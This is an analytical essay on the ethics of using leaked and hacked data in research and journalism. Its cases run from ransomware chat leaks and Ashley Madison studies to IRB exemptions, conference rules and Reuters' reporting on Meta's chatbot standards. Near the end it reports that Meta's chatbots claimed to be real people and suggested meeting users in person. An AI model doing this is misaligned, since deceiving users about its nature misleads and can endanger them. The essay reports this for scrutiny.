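In February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked the internal chats of Conti, a ransomware gang. Ransomware gangs lock victims' files and demand payment to release them. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, used over 168,000 of the messages to study Conti as a business.

The researchers labelled all 666 Bitcoin addresses in the chats by purpose, such as salary or ransom. They also noticed that the gang often divided a ransom as soon as it arrived, sending a fixed percentage to its core team and the rest to the partner who had carried out the attack. Because Bitcoin transactions are public, they could search for other addresses that split money this way and had links to the leaked ones. They found $83.9 million in likely ransom payments to Conti and its predecessor. Over 90% of the payments they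 identified to Conti came through two sources, so investigators could start with those.

Gray and colleagues argue that their use of the chats was justified because the leak was already widely available and the members used pseudonyms that are hard to connect to real people. The researchers did not try to identify anyone, and they left out real names even when these were public.

This is a good defence of studying the gang's leaders, but it applies less well to some other people. Some of Conti's employees did not know that they were working for criminals. The researchers also published the labelled addresses and pointed out that many salaries went to exchanges that check their customers' identities. They named nobody, but they made it easier for the police to do so. That may well be desirable, but the ethics section does not discuss it. It also does not consider the organisations that Conti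 extorted, although the labels included the names of victims who had paid.

In May 2025, someone hacked LockBit, another ransomware gang, and published its database. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) analysed 51 of the gang's negotiations with victims. They excluded the victims' replies from this part of the analysis so that these would not obscure the gang's tactics. They also compared usernames with those in an earlier leak, and concluded that at least seven members had probably stayed on after a police raid. Linking accounts across leaks is harmless enough when they belong to ransomware gang members, but would be alarming if they belonged to patients or chatbot users.

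Using leaked data about extremists is harder to justify, because many of them have committed no crime. Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025) describe in *Ethical conundrums* how an Australian university approved a study of hacked data from Iron March, a neo-fascist forum, and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. They worked through the six requirements that Ienca and Vayena proposed: benefits that outweigh risks, data available nowhere else, consent, a traceable source, privacy, and approval by an ethics board.

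Waldek and colleagues argued for a waiver of consent, because asking for it would have meant identifying thousands of people. Some of them might have since left the movement, and a letter from a researcher could shame them or even draw them back. Others might have harassed the researchers. These are better reasons than inconvenience, which is often the real reason researchers don't ask for consent.

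### Studying private individuals

In 2015, hackers stole user records from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The data included more than 30 million email addresses, as well as names, sexual orientations and payment histories. Waldek and colleagues link the leak to broken relationships, suicides, and imprisonment in countries that ban homosexuality.

In 2018, the academic blog Research Whisperer compared five papers that had used this data:

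- Chohaney and Panozzo mapped users by city. They described the suicides and the danger to gay users, and published nothing from which a reader could identify or locate anyone.
- Arfer and Jones compared membership with voter registration records. They discussed the Nazi hypothermia data, and argued that refusing to use the leak would be "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted".
- Grieser, Li and Simonov used email addresses to compare companies' share of users with their record of fraud. They reported an exemption from ethics review because the data was anonymised, aggregated and public.
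- Griffin, Kruger and Maturana looked for chief executives and finance chiefs among the users. They said that lawyers thought the data permissible to use.
- Chen, Xia and Zhang related companies' share of users to their borrowing costs, and did not discuss ethics.

The amount of justification bears little relation to how intrusive the study was. Griffin and his colleagues had to pick out individual people, but they answered a legal question instead of an ethical one. Chohaney and Panozzo took the most care, although they needed only totals for each city. A short statement does not prove that nobody thought about the issue. Arfer later explained that his university had certified his study as exempt only after what he understood to be a full committee review and long discussions with a lawyer. Other researchers could have learned from that discussion if the paper had described it. Precedents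 are also hard to find, since Waldek and colleagues found only one academic paper that used the Ashley Madison data.

Researchers who decide against using leaked data seldom publish their reasons, but Nathaniel Poor and Roei Davidson did in *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data* (2016). They were studying Patreon, a website where people fund artists and other creators, and planned to collect its public pages with a program. They could not be sure of finding every project this way, and the company did not answer their email. Then hackers released the whole site, including private messages and passwords.

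One of the two researchers thought the data was now public, like a newspaper archive, while the other thought that using it would fail several ethical tests. They asked the Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR) mailing list for advice, and nobody there said they would use the data without reservations. One contributor made the incentive argument and added that the precedent would be hard to reverse.

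Poor and Davidson decided not to use the data. They could not reliably separate public from private information in it, and might see private messages while cleaning the files. They also had no consent, and might seem to be legitimising a crime. Their most practical reason was that they could collect most of the data lawfully. As they put it, "We want this data, but we don't need it". They had earlier said that an incomplete sample would leave them unsure of their conclusions, so they were accepting a weaker study of crowdfunding to avoid reading strangers' messages. That seems right, given how little harm a gap in that research would do. Waldek and colleagues also considered whether they needed the Iron March data, and decided to use it because they had no comparable source.

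In *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach*, Abramova and Böhme (2023) contacted the victims of a leak, as Chiasson had suggested in 2012. In December 2020, someone had published the names, home addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of about 272,000 customers of Ledger, a company that sells small devices for storing the keys to cryptocurrency. Abramova and Böhme used the email addresses to invite some of these customers to a survey about what had happened to them since.

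Abramova and Böhme took unusually thorough precautions. They deleted everything except the email addresses, kept these on a drive in a safe, and erased them when recruitment ended. They also consulted their university's data protection officer, obtained approval from its ethics board, and notified Ledger. Each person received one message without their name in it, and had to consent before starting the survey.

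The researchers sent about 31,600 invitations and received 104 usable responses. Ten respondents reported financial losses since the breach, though only four of the losses seemed likely to be connected with it. Two had received convincing parcels containing tampered wallets. Thirty were at least moderately worried about their physical safety because criminals now knew where they lived. Victims chose to share this information, which researchers could hardly have learned from the stolen file alone.

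But the researchers sent about 300 unsolicited emails for every usable response, to people fraudsters were already bombarding. Eleven recipients objected to the use of their addresses and six asked for erasure. Some phoned university staff to check that the invitation was genuine. Abramova and Böhme admit that they had not foreseen this burden, or that customers might report the survey to Ledger as a scam and create work for its support staff. The Kantian argument in Scenario B ruled out contacting victims in this way, and the objections show that some of Ledger's customers did mind.

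### Four working norms, unevenly followed

Researchers in these cases disagree about when a study is worth doing, but they broadly agree that a study should not involve stealing the data, redistributing it or identifying anyone, and that researchers should explain what they did.

The rule against stealing data is the best established. In 2010, a group called Goatse Security used a flaw in an AT&T service to collect the email addresses of 114,000 iPad users, then gave them to a news site. One member was sentenced to 41 months in prison. Thomas and colleagues accept that looking for such a flaw can be ethical, but object that the group took far more data than it needed to demonstrate the flaw and shared it without first warning AT&T.

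Most researchers promise not to identify anyone, but those who studied executives on Ashley Madison did not. Redistributing the data is a more common failing, partly because researchers have a scientific duty to let others check their results. Controlled sharing is the best compromise available. Distributed Denial of Secrets, which holds the Gab data, gives the full release only to journalists and researchers it has verified, and Waldek and colleagues had to apply for access.

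Researchers are least reliable at explaining their ethical decisions. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. They found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers and a dedicated ethics section in 270. These conferences therefore still accepted papers that did not discuss ethics. But many of the 839 were theoretical or proposed new designs, and may have had little to discuss, so the figures do not measure how often researchers who use leaked data leave ethics out.

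Even when researchers write about ethics, they may reveal very little. *KAPG* (2025), a study of password guessing based on twelve leaked datasets, states that the data is public and widely used, and that the researchers "always adhere to strict ethical norms". The statement does not name these norms. One of the 24 security researchers Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed thought reviewers cannot determine whether a study was ethical, only whether its authors have addressed the ethical issues in writing.

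## What do ethics boards and publication venues require?

Researchers who use leaked data mostly set their own limits, but an ethics board can stop a study before it starts, and a journal or conference can refuse to publish it afterwards. US rules limit the boards' influence by exempting research on publicly available information, even when a criminal made it public.

### How a proposal passes through a board

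Federally funded research on people in the United States falls under the Common Rule, a regulation that many government agencies share. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires an ethics board to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. The board may invite outside experts, who can advise but not vote.

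A proposal to study leaked data goes through these steps:

1. The board or its staff decide whether the study involves human subjects. It does if the researchers will use identifiable private information about living people.
2. They check whether an exemption applies. If one does, the study can usually skip the remaining steps, although a university may still want its board to confirm the exemption.
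3. If no exemption applies, the board considers whether the researchers have kept the risks low, and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits.
4. It considers whether the choice of subjects is fair and whether the researchers will protect people's privacy.
5. It requires consent or agrees to waive it. A waiver is possible if the study poses minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life, and would be impossible without one.

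A leaked system prompt normally falls outside the regulation at the first step, because it describes a product and contains nothing about a living person. Stolen chatbot conversations are different because, under the regulation, information is private if a person provided it for a specific purpose and "can reasonably expect" that it "will not be made public". Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness has that expectation.

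### The public-data gap

One exemption covers secondary research on "identifiable private information" that is "publicly available". The regulation does not define "publicly available", and the exemption sets no condition on how the information became public. Read literally, it would exempt research on stolen medical records from the usual review if the thief had posted them on an open website.

A neighbouring exemption covers researchers who record data without identifying the people in it, but they must not contact or re-identify anyone. The public-data exemption has no such restriction, so researchers who rely on it may study named individuals. Researchers therefore have more freedom with stolen records that anyone can download than with lawfully held records that omit names.

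Some institutions define public data by access alone. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Research Using Publicly Available Data* (2022) applies the term to data that anyone can get "without the need for special qualifications, permissions, or privileges". In *irb approach to data like panama papers / wikileaks / etc?*, a 2016 message to the AoIR mailing list, Kalev Leetaru asked how boards were treating breached data. He wrote that researchers at several major US institutions had already shown him their approval forms. Their boards had accepted that anything people could download openly was exempt, however sensitive. He gathered these forms informally, so they show that boards have made such decisions but not how often.

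Other readings of the rule are narrower. In 2013, a committee that advises HHS suggested that information could count as public if it is "legally available to any Internet user" without special permission. The word "legally" might exclude stolen data, though in many places it is legal to read a leaked file. The committee also thought that information people post intentionally should usually count as public, but victims of a theft did not post theirs. Boards are free to ignore these recommendations.

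SACHRP returned to the problem nine years later in *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It called the exemption for secondary data "particularly problematic" when researchers treat social media posts as publicly available, and concluded that much AI research complies with the rules without adequately protecting people. The committee was worried about posts that people had chosen to share, and its argument is stronger for stolen messages.

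Even if the government closed this gap, boards would still overlook some of the harms that matter most in AI safety. Under the Common Rule, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. SACHRP expects most boards to take this to mean that they should ignore harm to groups, such as profiling. In a study of leaked passwords, a board that followed the rule closely would not consider harm to people whose passwords had not leaked.

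The University of Wolverhampton's *Toward Ethical Research Using Datasets of Illicit Origin*, which adapts the work of Thomas and colleagues for the university's reviewers, asks applicants to describe the likely harms and benefits and their safeguards. It warns that anonymising a large, detailed dataset is practically impossible, so a promise to remove names should not satisfy a reviewer.

### Starting from how the data was released

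In *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, Boustead and Herr (2020) proposed a framework for political scientists and the boards that review their work. They want researchers to first find out how the data became public, because this affects both the risk to people and the quality of the evidence.

Their first concern is whether a board should review the study at all. They want the board to check whether the data contains names, addresses, internet addresses or other identifying details, and whether someone could identify people by combining the data with another dataset. This check has to continue during the study, since leakers often release files in stages. If the people in the data had reason to expect privacy, boards should be "extraordinarily hesitant" to decide that a leak has made their information public.

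If the board does review the study, Boustead and Herr think researchers should normally get consent, and when they cannot, they must show that the study adds only minimal risk. The board should consider how sensitive the data is, how vulnerable the people are, how the leak happened, and whether the researchers' own cleaning and labelling will make people easier to find. Asking for consent has a drawback, because it may be how someone learns that their data has leaked.

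The framework is most useful for judging whether the data are reliable. Boustead and Herr point out that leakers may have reasons to alter a file or to release only part of it. They also describe how leakers hide their motives, as when Russian intelligence agencies passed stolen files to WikiLeaks so that the release would look less partisan. Researchers should find out who had an incentive to change the data, and compare copies of the same document where they can. Reliability is also an ethical matter, because a study of faked or selectively edited records exposes people to risk without producing knowledge.

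Boustead and Herr also apply the principle of justice to the way leaks happen. People who use services with poor security, or who cannot opt out of data collection, are more likely to have their data leaked, so they bear more of the burden of any research on it. The same would apply to chatbots if the least secure services were also the cheapest. Boustead and Herr think it is probably wrong to use leaked data that concerns only a disadvantaged community. They also object to research that targets such a community, for example by training a program on leaked messages to recognise LGBTQ people by their writing.

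A real study could follow most of this advice. The researchers who used the Conti chats, for example, knew roughly who had leaked them and why, though they could not have been sure that the leaker, who opposed the gang, had released everything. With many other leaks, nobody knows who was responsible, and a board can then get little from the framework beyond a reason for caution.

The focus on release also has a weakness. For someone whose chatbot messages are now online, it makes little difference whether a thief took them or an engineer left a server open. A board that considers only the risk a study adds will also find research easiest to approve when thieves have already spread the data widely. Boustead and Herr partly avoid this by making consent the normal requirement, but this works only if boards take that requirement seriously.

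### Six requirements for hacked data

Ienca and Vayena consider the use of hacked data unethical by default, mainly because it violates consent and privacy, according to *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?*, a summary from Ienca's university, EPFL. The table lists their six requirements for an exception, as reported in The Register's *Is it OK to use stolen data?* (2021), with an assessment of whether a real study could meet them.

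| Requirement | What researchers must do | Can a real study meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit | Show that the study has high social value and that its benefits clearly outweigh possible harms | Often, for data about serious crime. It is harder for private individuals, since nobody knows how many of them a study could hurt |
| Uniqueness | Show that conventional methods could not have produced the data | Sometimes. The Patreon researchers could collect most of what they needed from public pages |
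| Consent | Obtain explicit consent to use identifiable data or, if that is impossible, proceed only with minimal risk and obvious benefits | Hardly ever by obtaining consent, so nearly every study depends on the exception |
| Traceability | Record how and where they obtained the data | In part. They can record where they downloaded it, but often not what happened to it before that |
| Privacy | Say when they used identifiable data without consent, and how they protected people | Usually, if they publish only totals. Long conversations are harder, because their content can identify the writer |
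| Board approval | Have an ethics board review the study | Only if they have access to a board that is willing to review it |

The uniqueness requirement is easier to satisfy than it looks, because researchers choose their own questions. If they ask how people used one chatbot in one month, they can answer only with the leaked logs. A board should therefore ask whether the wider question, such as how chatbots respond to users in distress, depends on those logs. Researchers might be able to answer it well enough with volunteers or invented conversations.

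Ienca described the requirements somewhat differently in an interview, ETH News' *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data*. He left out consent and included a condition that the study must not put anyone at greater risk than the hack already has. This is much stricter than weighing risks against benefits. A survey of a leak's victims might fail the condition because each email could cause some distress. Almost any study that keeps another copy of the data might also fail. Taken literally, the condition would rule out some worthwhile research with very small risks, so weighing risks against benefits seems better.

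He also gave a reason for traceability unrelated to checking results: if researchers must say where their data came from, other scientists are less likely to feel pushed into stealing data themselves. He argued that an ethics committee, not the researchers, should judge compliance, and suggested writing this into the law on human research. That would close the public-data gap for hacked material.

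Boards can also close the gap by choice. Mooso (2024), in *An Ethical Review Framework for Studies of Leaked Data*, describes how a board applied the six requirements to a study that was probably exempt. Ben Mooso, of the University of California San Diego, doesn't name the researcher or the countries. Journalists had leaked data about the armed forces of a country at war with their own. The researcher wanted to combine the data with a list of surnames and their usual ethnic origins to find out whether the army's promotions were ethnically biased.

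The board sought advice from a consultant who knew the country. The consultant thought the study would probably only confirm what the soldiers already knew. The researcher confirmed that they had played no part in the leak and that the data could not be obtained by conventional means, such as a freedom of information request. They also had a plan for protecting the study's new inferences about people's ethnicity. The board found that the study met the ethical requirements and qualified for the public-data exemption.

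Mooso is candid that one reason to review exempt research is that it may have an "ick" factor. His local experts added a seventh requirement, authenticity, because a leaker may have manipulated the data. The researcher had to compare the data with the known ethnic make-up of the country and its army. This check could catch crude forgery, but it could also mislead, since the ethnic make-up of an army that discriminates in recruitment would not match the population's.

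The consultant's advice bears on both the risk and the benefit of a study. If soldiers already know that promotions are biased, a study is less likely to provoke anger or reprisals, but they also learn less from it. Its benefit then depends on whether outsiders would act on the evidence.

### How one board approved a study of far-right platforms

Waldek and colleagues organised their application for the Iron March and Gab data around the same six requirements. They wanted the data for a doctoral project on which online behaviour tends to come before offline violence. Iron March had more than 1,500 accounts, and the Gab data held over 40 million posts. In Australia, the data did not qualify as exempt public data because it revealed people's politics, religion and sexual orientation, which the country's privacy law protects as sensitive information. But they found nothing about hacked data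 in the national statement on research ethics.

Their argument that the data was unique is unusually specific. Iron March's members wrote before extremists became more careful about surveillance, so they spoke more freely than people on later forums. The site was also an old-fashioned message board, and one hack captured all of it, while a hack of a newer service such as Telegram would more likely expose only some channels. The Gab data included private and public posts, so the team could compare how people wrote in each. Gab has since taken steps to block scraping.

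The team had to answer an objection from the debate over Nazi data, that using such data without consent violates the victims again. They replied that contacting people for consent, including former extremists, would do more harm than waiving the requirement. They added that extremists were unlikely to agree to research that worked against their aims, and said openly that they were siding with liberal democracy.

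Expecting people to refuse is a weak reason to waive consent, because if they would refuse to take part, that is normally a reason to leave them out. The waiver is easier to defend on the grounds that the research might help prevent violence and that contacting people could cause harm.

The team promised not to share the Gab data, to replace usernames with codes, to avoid quoting where possible, and to redact or paraphrase any passage they had to quote. They admit that these precautions cannot fully protect the users, since both datasets are available elsewhere and other people have already published details that identify some users. The team also promised to report any specific threat to public safety, although removing names makes it harder to tell the authorities whom to look for.

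They also considered the welfare of the researchers, which Ienca and Vayena do not mention. Some members of the team belonged to groups that the far right attacks. The team limited how long anyone could look at the material and arranged mental health support. Using an existing dataset also protected the researchers, because nobody had to join an extremist forum to collect the posts.

The board approved the study and waived consent. Waldek and colleagues give much of the credit to the chair, who discussed their concerns with them before they applied. They report their own reasoning in much more detail than the board's, so it is hard to know which arguments persuaded its members. Most of the arguments depend on the danger violent extremists pose to others, so researchers applying to study ordinary people's leaked conversations could not use them.

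### What conference reviewers can demand

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where volunteer reviewers see a study only after it is finished. The main security conferences have changed their ethics rules several times in recent years. For its 2026 symposium, USENIX (2025) required every paper to discuss research ethics and rejected without review any that did not.

For 2027, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) makes an ethics appendix "strongly encouraged" instead of compulsory. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and its implications. They may ask authors for more information, and the organisers can reject a paper on ethical grounds.

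The call for papers has no separate rule for leaked data. Under its guidance, studies that use established methods should need only limited ethical analysis, so that more effort goes to studies with new or substantial risks. This is sensible in general, but password researchers could easily present the use of stolen lists as an established method. Thomas and colleagues considered earlier use of leaked data a weak justification, so a reviewer would be right to ask for a better one.

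USENIX still recommends its more detailed 2026 guidelines. *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2* (Li, 2026), a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, explains the analysis that authors should do under them. Authors should consider everyone the research might affect, including companies, the researchers themselves and society at large. They should cover the effects of the research itself and the current and future effects of publishing it. Conference reviewers can therefore raise long-term harms that American boards must leave aside, such as a published method that would help criminals misuse a model.

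The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy is stricter about paperwork. For 2027, all authors must complete an ethics field when they register a paper, even if only to enter "None". If the paper involves personally identifiable or otherwise sensitive data, they must explain in detail how they reduced the harm to the people concerned. Reviewers can refer a paper to a research ethics committee, which may recommend rejecting it for ethical or legal reasons.

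The symposium also publishes a short review with each accepted paper, in which the reviewers list their remaining concerns. Authors may add a reply. The symposium can therefore accept a paper that uses leaked data while showing readers that the reviewers had doubts.

These conferences do not treat a university board's approval as proof that research was ethical. The template for ACM CCS 2026, another leading security conference, describes board approval as "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient" to show this, so a reviewer can question a study even if a board has declared it exempt.

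Open-science rules can harm the people in leaked data. USENIX wants authors to publish their datasets and code so that others can check the results. It allows exceptions, such as when publication would harm the people studied, but still asks authors to show reviewers the material if at all possible. Sending reviewers stolen conversations would expose the people in them again. Authors should decline to share them and explain why, which the rules allow where there are legal constraints.

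Machine-learning conferences have done something similar. In its 2023 code of ethics, NeurIPS expected authors who built a dataset from real people's data to ask for consent or explain why they could not. It also told authors not to use a dataset that its creators had withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it. In 2024, ICML began requiring each paper to include a statement of its wider impact, but authors can easily write one about what a new model might do without mentioning where the data came from.

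### Withdrawing data and retracting papers

Once researchers have published data, it is hard to take back. In 2016, two Danish graduate students collected profiles from the dating site OkCupid and posted them with usernames, ages and details of sexual preferences. They said the information was already public. According to Waldek and colleagues, the Open Science Framework, which hosted the files, removed them after OkCupid made a copyright claim. Concerns about the users' privacy had not led to their removal. The students faced no disciplinary action.

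An earlier OkCupid dataset stayed available unredacted for longer. Two other researchers had published it in a statistics education journal in 2015 with the company's permission, although it included identifiable information. Two critics reported in 2021 that they had persuaded the researchers to redact it. The company's permission and publication in a respectable journal probably made the dataset look safe.

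Withdrawing a dataset often fails to stop its use, even when its creators want it withdrawn. *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets for recognising faces or people. The creators of two of them, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism over privacy. Researchers kept using copies of both, as well as new datasets derived from them. Deleting the hosted file does not remove versions that others have already downloaded, renamed or combined with other data.

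Journals can also retract papers. Rogers and colleagues (2019), in *BMJ Open*, reviewed 445 papers on transplants in China, where some of the organs may have come from executed prisoners. About 92% of the papers did not say whether any did, and 99% did not report that the donors had consented. Yet 73% reported approval from an ethics board. The boards had presumably considered the patients who received the organs but not the donors. Rogers and colleagues called for the papers to be retracted, and journals later retracted some of them.

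A board could make the same mistake with leaked data if it checked how carefully the researchers will store a file but didn't consider the people whose messages are in it.

### Should journals refuse to publish?

A journal that publishes unethical research rewards the people who did it, and may encourage others. It also gives the work respectability and brings it to a wider audience. But refusing to publish cannot undo what happened to the people in the study, and may mean that nobody benefits from the research.

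Both arguments appeared in a dispute over AI research. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there to test how persuasive they were. Some came from accounts that posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum's users had not consented to the experiment, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

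The moderators asked the university to block publication. Its ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but initially replied that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

Refusing publication makes most sense in a case like this, because the researchers acted unethically themselves and publication would have rewarded them. But a draft had already circulated with the claim that the AI comments were several times as persuasive as human ones. People can still repeat that claim, but other scientists have no full paper to check it against.

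The argument for refusal is weaker when researchers study what someone else leaked, since refusing would deter few thieves. Political science provides an example of research that a ban could hinder. After WikiLeaks released more than 250,000 American diplomatic documents, *International Studies Quarterly* adopted a provisional policy against papers that used leaked documents in ways that might count as mishandling classified material. The political scientist Gabriel Michael used the documents to compare America's public and private positions in trade negotiations, and Boustead and Herr argue that he could not have done this work as well without secret material.

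The journal's policy covered classified documents, so it did little to protect private individuals in other leaks. A better policy would distinguish between the findings and the data. Editors could publish a useful result but refuse to host the leaked files, and require a clear statement of where the data came from. They should still reject a paper if its findings would themselves harm the people affected by the leak, for example by showing how to identify them.

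### Researchers without an ethics board

Many AI safety researchers work for companies, for small non-profit organisations or on their own. Tene and Polonetsky (2021) point out in *Beyond IRBs* that businesses not subject to the Common Rule also analyse large collections of personal data. Some companies have internal reviewers, but these reviewers work for an employer that may want the results. Leetaru found that even at universities, few of the computer scientists he spoke to had heard of IRBs or thought their research needed one.

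For researchers without an ethics board, the only outside check may be a conference's review, which happens after they have read the data. If they publish on a blog, there may be no check at all. Under Ienca and Vayena's requirements, they could not use hacked data unless they found a board. This seems right for private conversations, and a researcher can work with a university or pay an independent board. It is excessive for a leaked system prompt, which a university board would probably decline to review anyway. The researcher could instead answer the University of Wolverhampton's questions in writing before opening the file, and ask someone with no stake in the project to challenge the answers.

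## When do journalists publish leaked material, and do their reasons carry over to researchers?

Newsrooms regularly handle leaked material without an ethics board. Senior editors and lawyers decide whether a file is genuine and whether the public has a good enough reason to see it. Researchers can use much of this reasoning when they study a company's leaked rules or plans, but it applies far less to the private messages of people who have done nothing newsworthy.

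### What newsroom codes require

Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026) prohibits journalists from publishing material that someone acquired by accessing digital files without consent or removing documents without authority, except in the public interest. The public interest includes exposing crime, protecting health or safety, and preventing an organisation from misleading people. Journalists must be able to explain why they believed publication would serve the public interest and be proportionate to it. If an outsider offers them such material, they should consult the managing editor and the lawyers immediately, even if the paper never publishes it.

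Before intruding on anyone's privacy, Guardian journalists should also work through five questions, adapted from the writing of David Omand, a former UK security and intelligence coordinator:

1. Is there sufficient cause, given the harm that the intrusion might do?
2. Is the motive sound, in that the public would benefit from publication?
3. Are the methods in proportion to the seriousness of the story?
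4. Has someone senior enough authorised the intrusion?
5. Is there a reasonable prospect of success? The code rules out "fishing expeditions".

Other newsrooms say more about sources. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists to cross-check information, to weigh an unnamed source's track record and motive, and to try to disprove a story as well as prove it. Journalists must also obtain information honestly and never pay for it. The Associated Press requires a reporter whose story depends on leaked documents to describe, as far as possible, how they were obtained, and to give the source's motive where relevant. Ethics & Journalism Initiative's *On Hacked Documents, Journalism and the Motives of Sources* argues that journalists explain sources' motives far too rarely.

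Newsrooms also try to avoid spreading the leak itself. Global Voices advises its writers not to link to downloadable files, because a lawyer warned that linking could look like taking part in the exposure.

Editors disagree about what to do when a leak is genuine but only moderately important. At a 2024 panel reported in the Ethics & Journalism Initiative's *Received Hacked Info?*, former BuzzFeed News editor Ben Smith argued for an "incredibly strong presumption toward publishing". Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Responsibly Report on Hacks and Disinformation* likewise advises newsrooms to ask how to report newsworthy hacked material rather than whether to. The Guardian's code, by contrast, puts the burden on the journalist who wants to publish.

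### What American law protects

The leading American case is *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision. Clary, Griffin and colleagues describe the facts in *A Journalist's Guide to Reporting on Information Illegally Obtained*. During contract negotiations for Pennsylvania teachers, the union's president told its negotiator by cellphone that if their demands were not met, they would have to go to people's homes "to blow off their front porches". Someone illegally recorded the call and left the tape in the mailbox of a local opponent of the union, who passed it to radio hosts. The hosts broadcast it, and the two union officials sued.

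The Court ruled that the First Amendment protected the broadcasters, even though they had reason to know the recording was illegal. They played no part in making it, they acquired the tape lawfully, and the conversation was about a matter of public concern. The Court drew on its 1971 Pentagon Papers decision, in which it refused to stop newspapers from publishing a leaked, secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War.

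Publication did not have to be urgent to be protected. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, the negotiations were over before the tape aired on the radio. That is encouraging for researchers, who publish slowly. The protection is also not limited to professional journalists. Clary and colleagues cite later rulings that protected a woman who posted an illegal recording online and social media users who shared another.

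But the ruling has limits, and several of them affect AI research:

- **Involvement in the theft.** An appeals court held that a television station could be liable after its reporter advised a source on how to make illegal recordings. Asking for material that someone has already stolen is usually safer. One court protected a publisher that had allegedly paid $5,000 for documents three days after the theft.
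- **Private matters.** Courts have refused to protect the publication of private text messages and of intimate conversations between a parent and child. Most stolen chatbot conversations would probably fall into the same category.
- **Trade secrets.** The Supreme Court left these open, and at least one later court refused to protect a trade secret that was not a matter of public concern. A company could make this argument about its source code.
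- **Duties of confidentiality.** A congressman who gave reporters an illegal recording lost his case because he sat on the ethics committee and owed it confidentiality. A researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement with an AI company may also be in a weaker position than an outsider.
- **Illegal possession.** A reporter who received child sexual abuse material could not use a journalistic purpose as a First Amendment defence.

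*Bartnicki* also concerned publication, but much of what researchers do with leaked data is copying and storing it. Clary and colleagues think it is unclear whether general laws against receiving stolen property could create risks for journalists, and researchers would face at least as much uncertainty.

In Britain, Guardian News & Media can rely on an exemption from most data protection duties, but only for personal data that it handles with a view to publication, and it must still keep the data secure. An archive that a researcher keeps in case it proves useful would fit such an exemption poorly.

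### From the Clinton emails to the Trump files

In 2016, Russian hackers stole emails from John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and WikiLeaks published them. News organisations covered them eagerly. *Why The New York Times, Washington Post, and Politico won't print leaked* (Bauder, 2024) cites a BBC story that promised "18 revelations" and a Vox article on Podesta's advice for making risotto. Kathleen Carroll, who ran the Associated Press at the time, told the 2024 panel that she was struck by how small many of the stories were.

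Some reporters received private offers of leaked material. DCLeaks, a website that distributed hacked emails, gave a Daily Caller reporter password-protected access to former secretary of state Colin Powell's emails. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that the resulting story did not mention the growing belief that Russia was behind the hack. The reporter said he had not known about the alleged link to Russia.

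Even accurate reporting of the leaks could mislead voters about the two campaigns, because the hackers released nothing comparable from Donald Trump's. Gulf News' *Hacking has made journalists tread carefully* says Moscow decided which way the coverage leaned.

In July 2024, someone calling himself "Robert" began sending Politico internal documents from Trump's campaign, including a 271-page report on JD Vance's weaknesses as a running mate. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* also received confidential campaign material. The campaign said Iranians had hacked it. Politico and the *Post* each reported that two people had confirmed the documents were authentic, but all three outlets initially described them only in broad terms. Politico's spokesperson said its editors found the origin of the documents more newsworthy than their contents. The *Times* would not explain its decision.

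Editors had become warier of helping a foreign government, but this was probably not the only reason for the change. WikiLeaks had published the Podesta emails online, so an outlet that ignored them in 2016 would only have left the story to its competitors. In 2024, the newsrooms could still keep the documents from the public. Much of the Vance report also consisted of past statements that reporters could find elsewhere.

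Some journalists thought the outlets had been too cautious. Jesse Eisinger of ProPublica told Bauder that they had "overlearned the lesson of 2016". He pointed out that the report might have revealed which of Vance's remarks worried the campaign most. He argued that once journalists know a document is accurate, its news value matters more than its source. The 2024 panel largely agreed that journalists should consider a source's motive but not base the decision to publish on it alone.

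AI researchers should worry about selective leaks for the same reason political reporters do. If someone leaked the internal safety tests of only one AI company, an accurate study of those tests could still leave readers thinking the company was worse than its rivals. Researchers should say what the leaker had to gain, if they know, and avoid ranking companies on evidence they have for only one of them.

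### Reuters and Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published two stories by Jeff Horwitz based partly on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints both stories. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

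Reuters checked the document with Meta, which confirmed that it was authentic. Horwitz also interviewed people familiar with how Meta trained its chatbots. Outside experts commented on what the rules meant. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, for example, distinguished between a platform that lets users post troubling material and one that produces it. The stories do not suggest that these experts helped authenticate the document.

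A Reuters reporter also tested the chatbots directly, and they often suggested meeting in person and claimed to be real people. This test required no leaked material, and it showed that the problem went beyond the wording of an internal document. Safety researchers could likewise use a leaked rule to decide what to test, then run the test on the public product.

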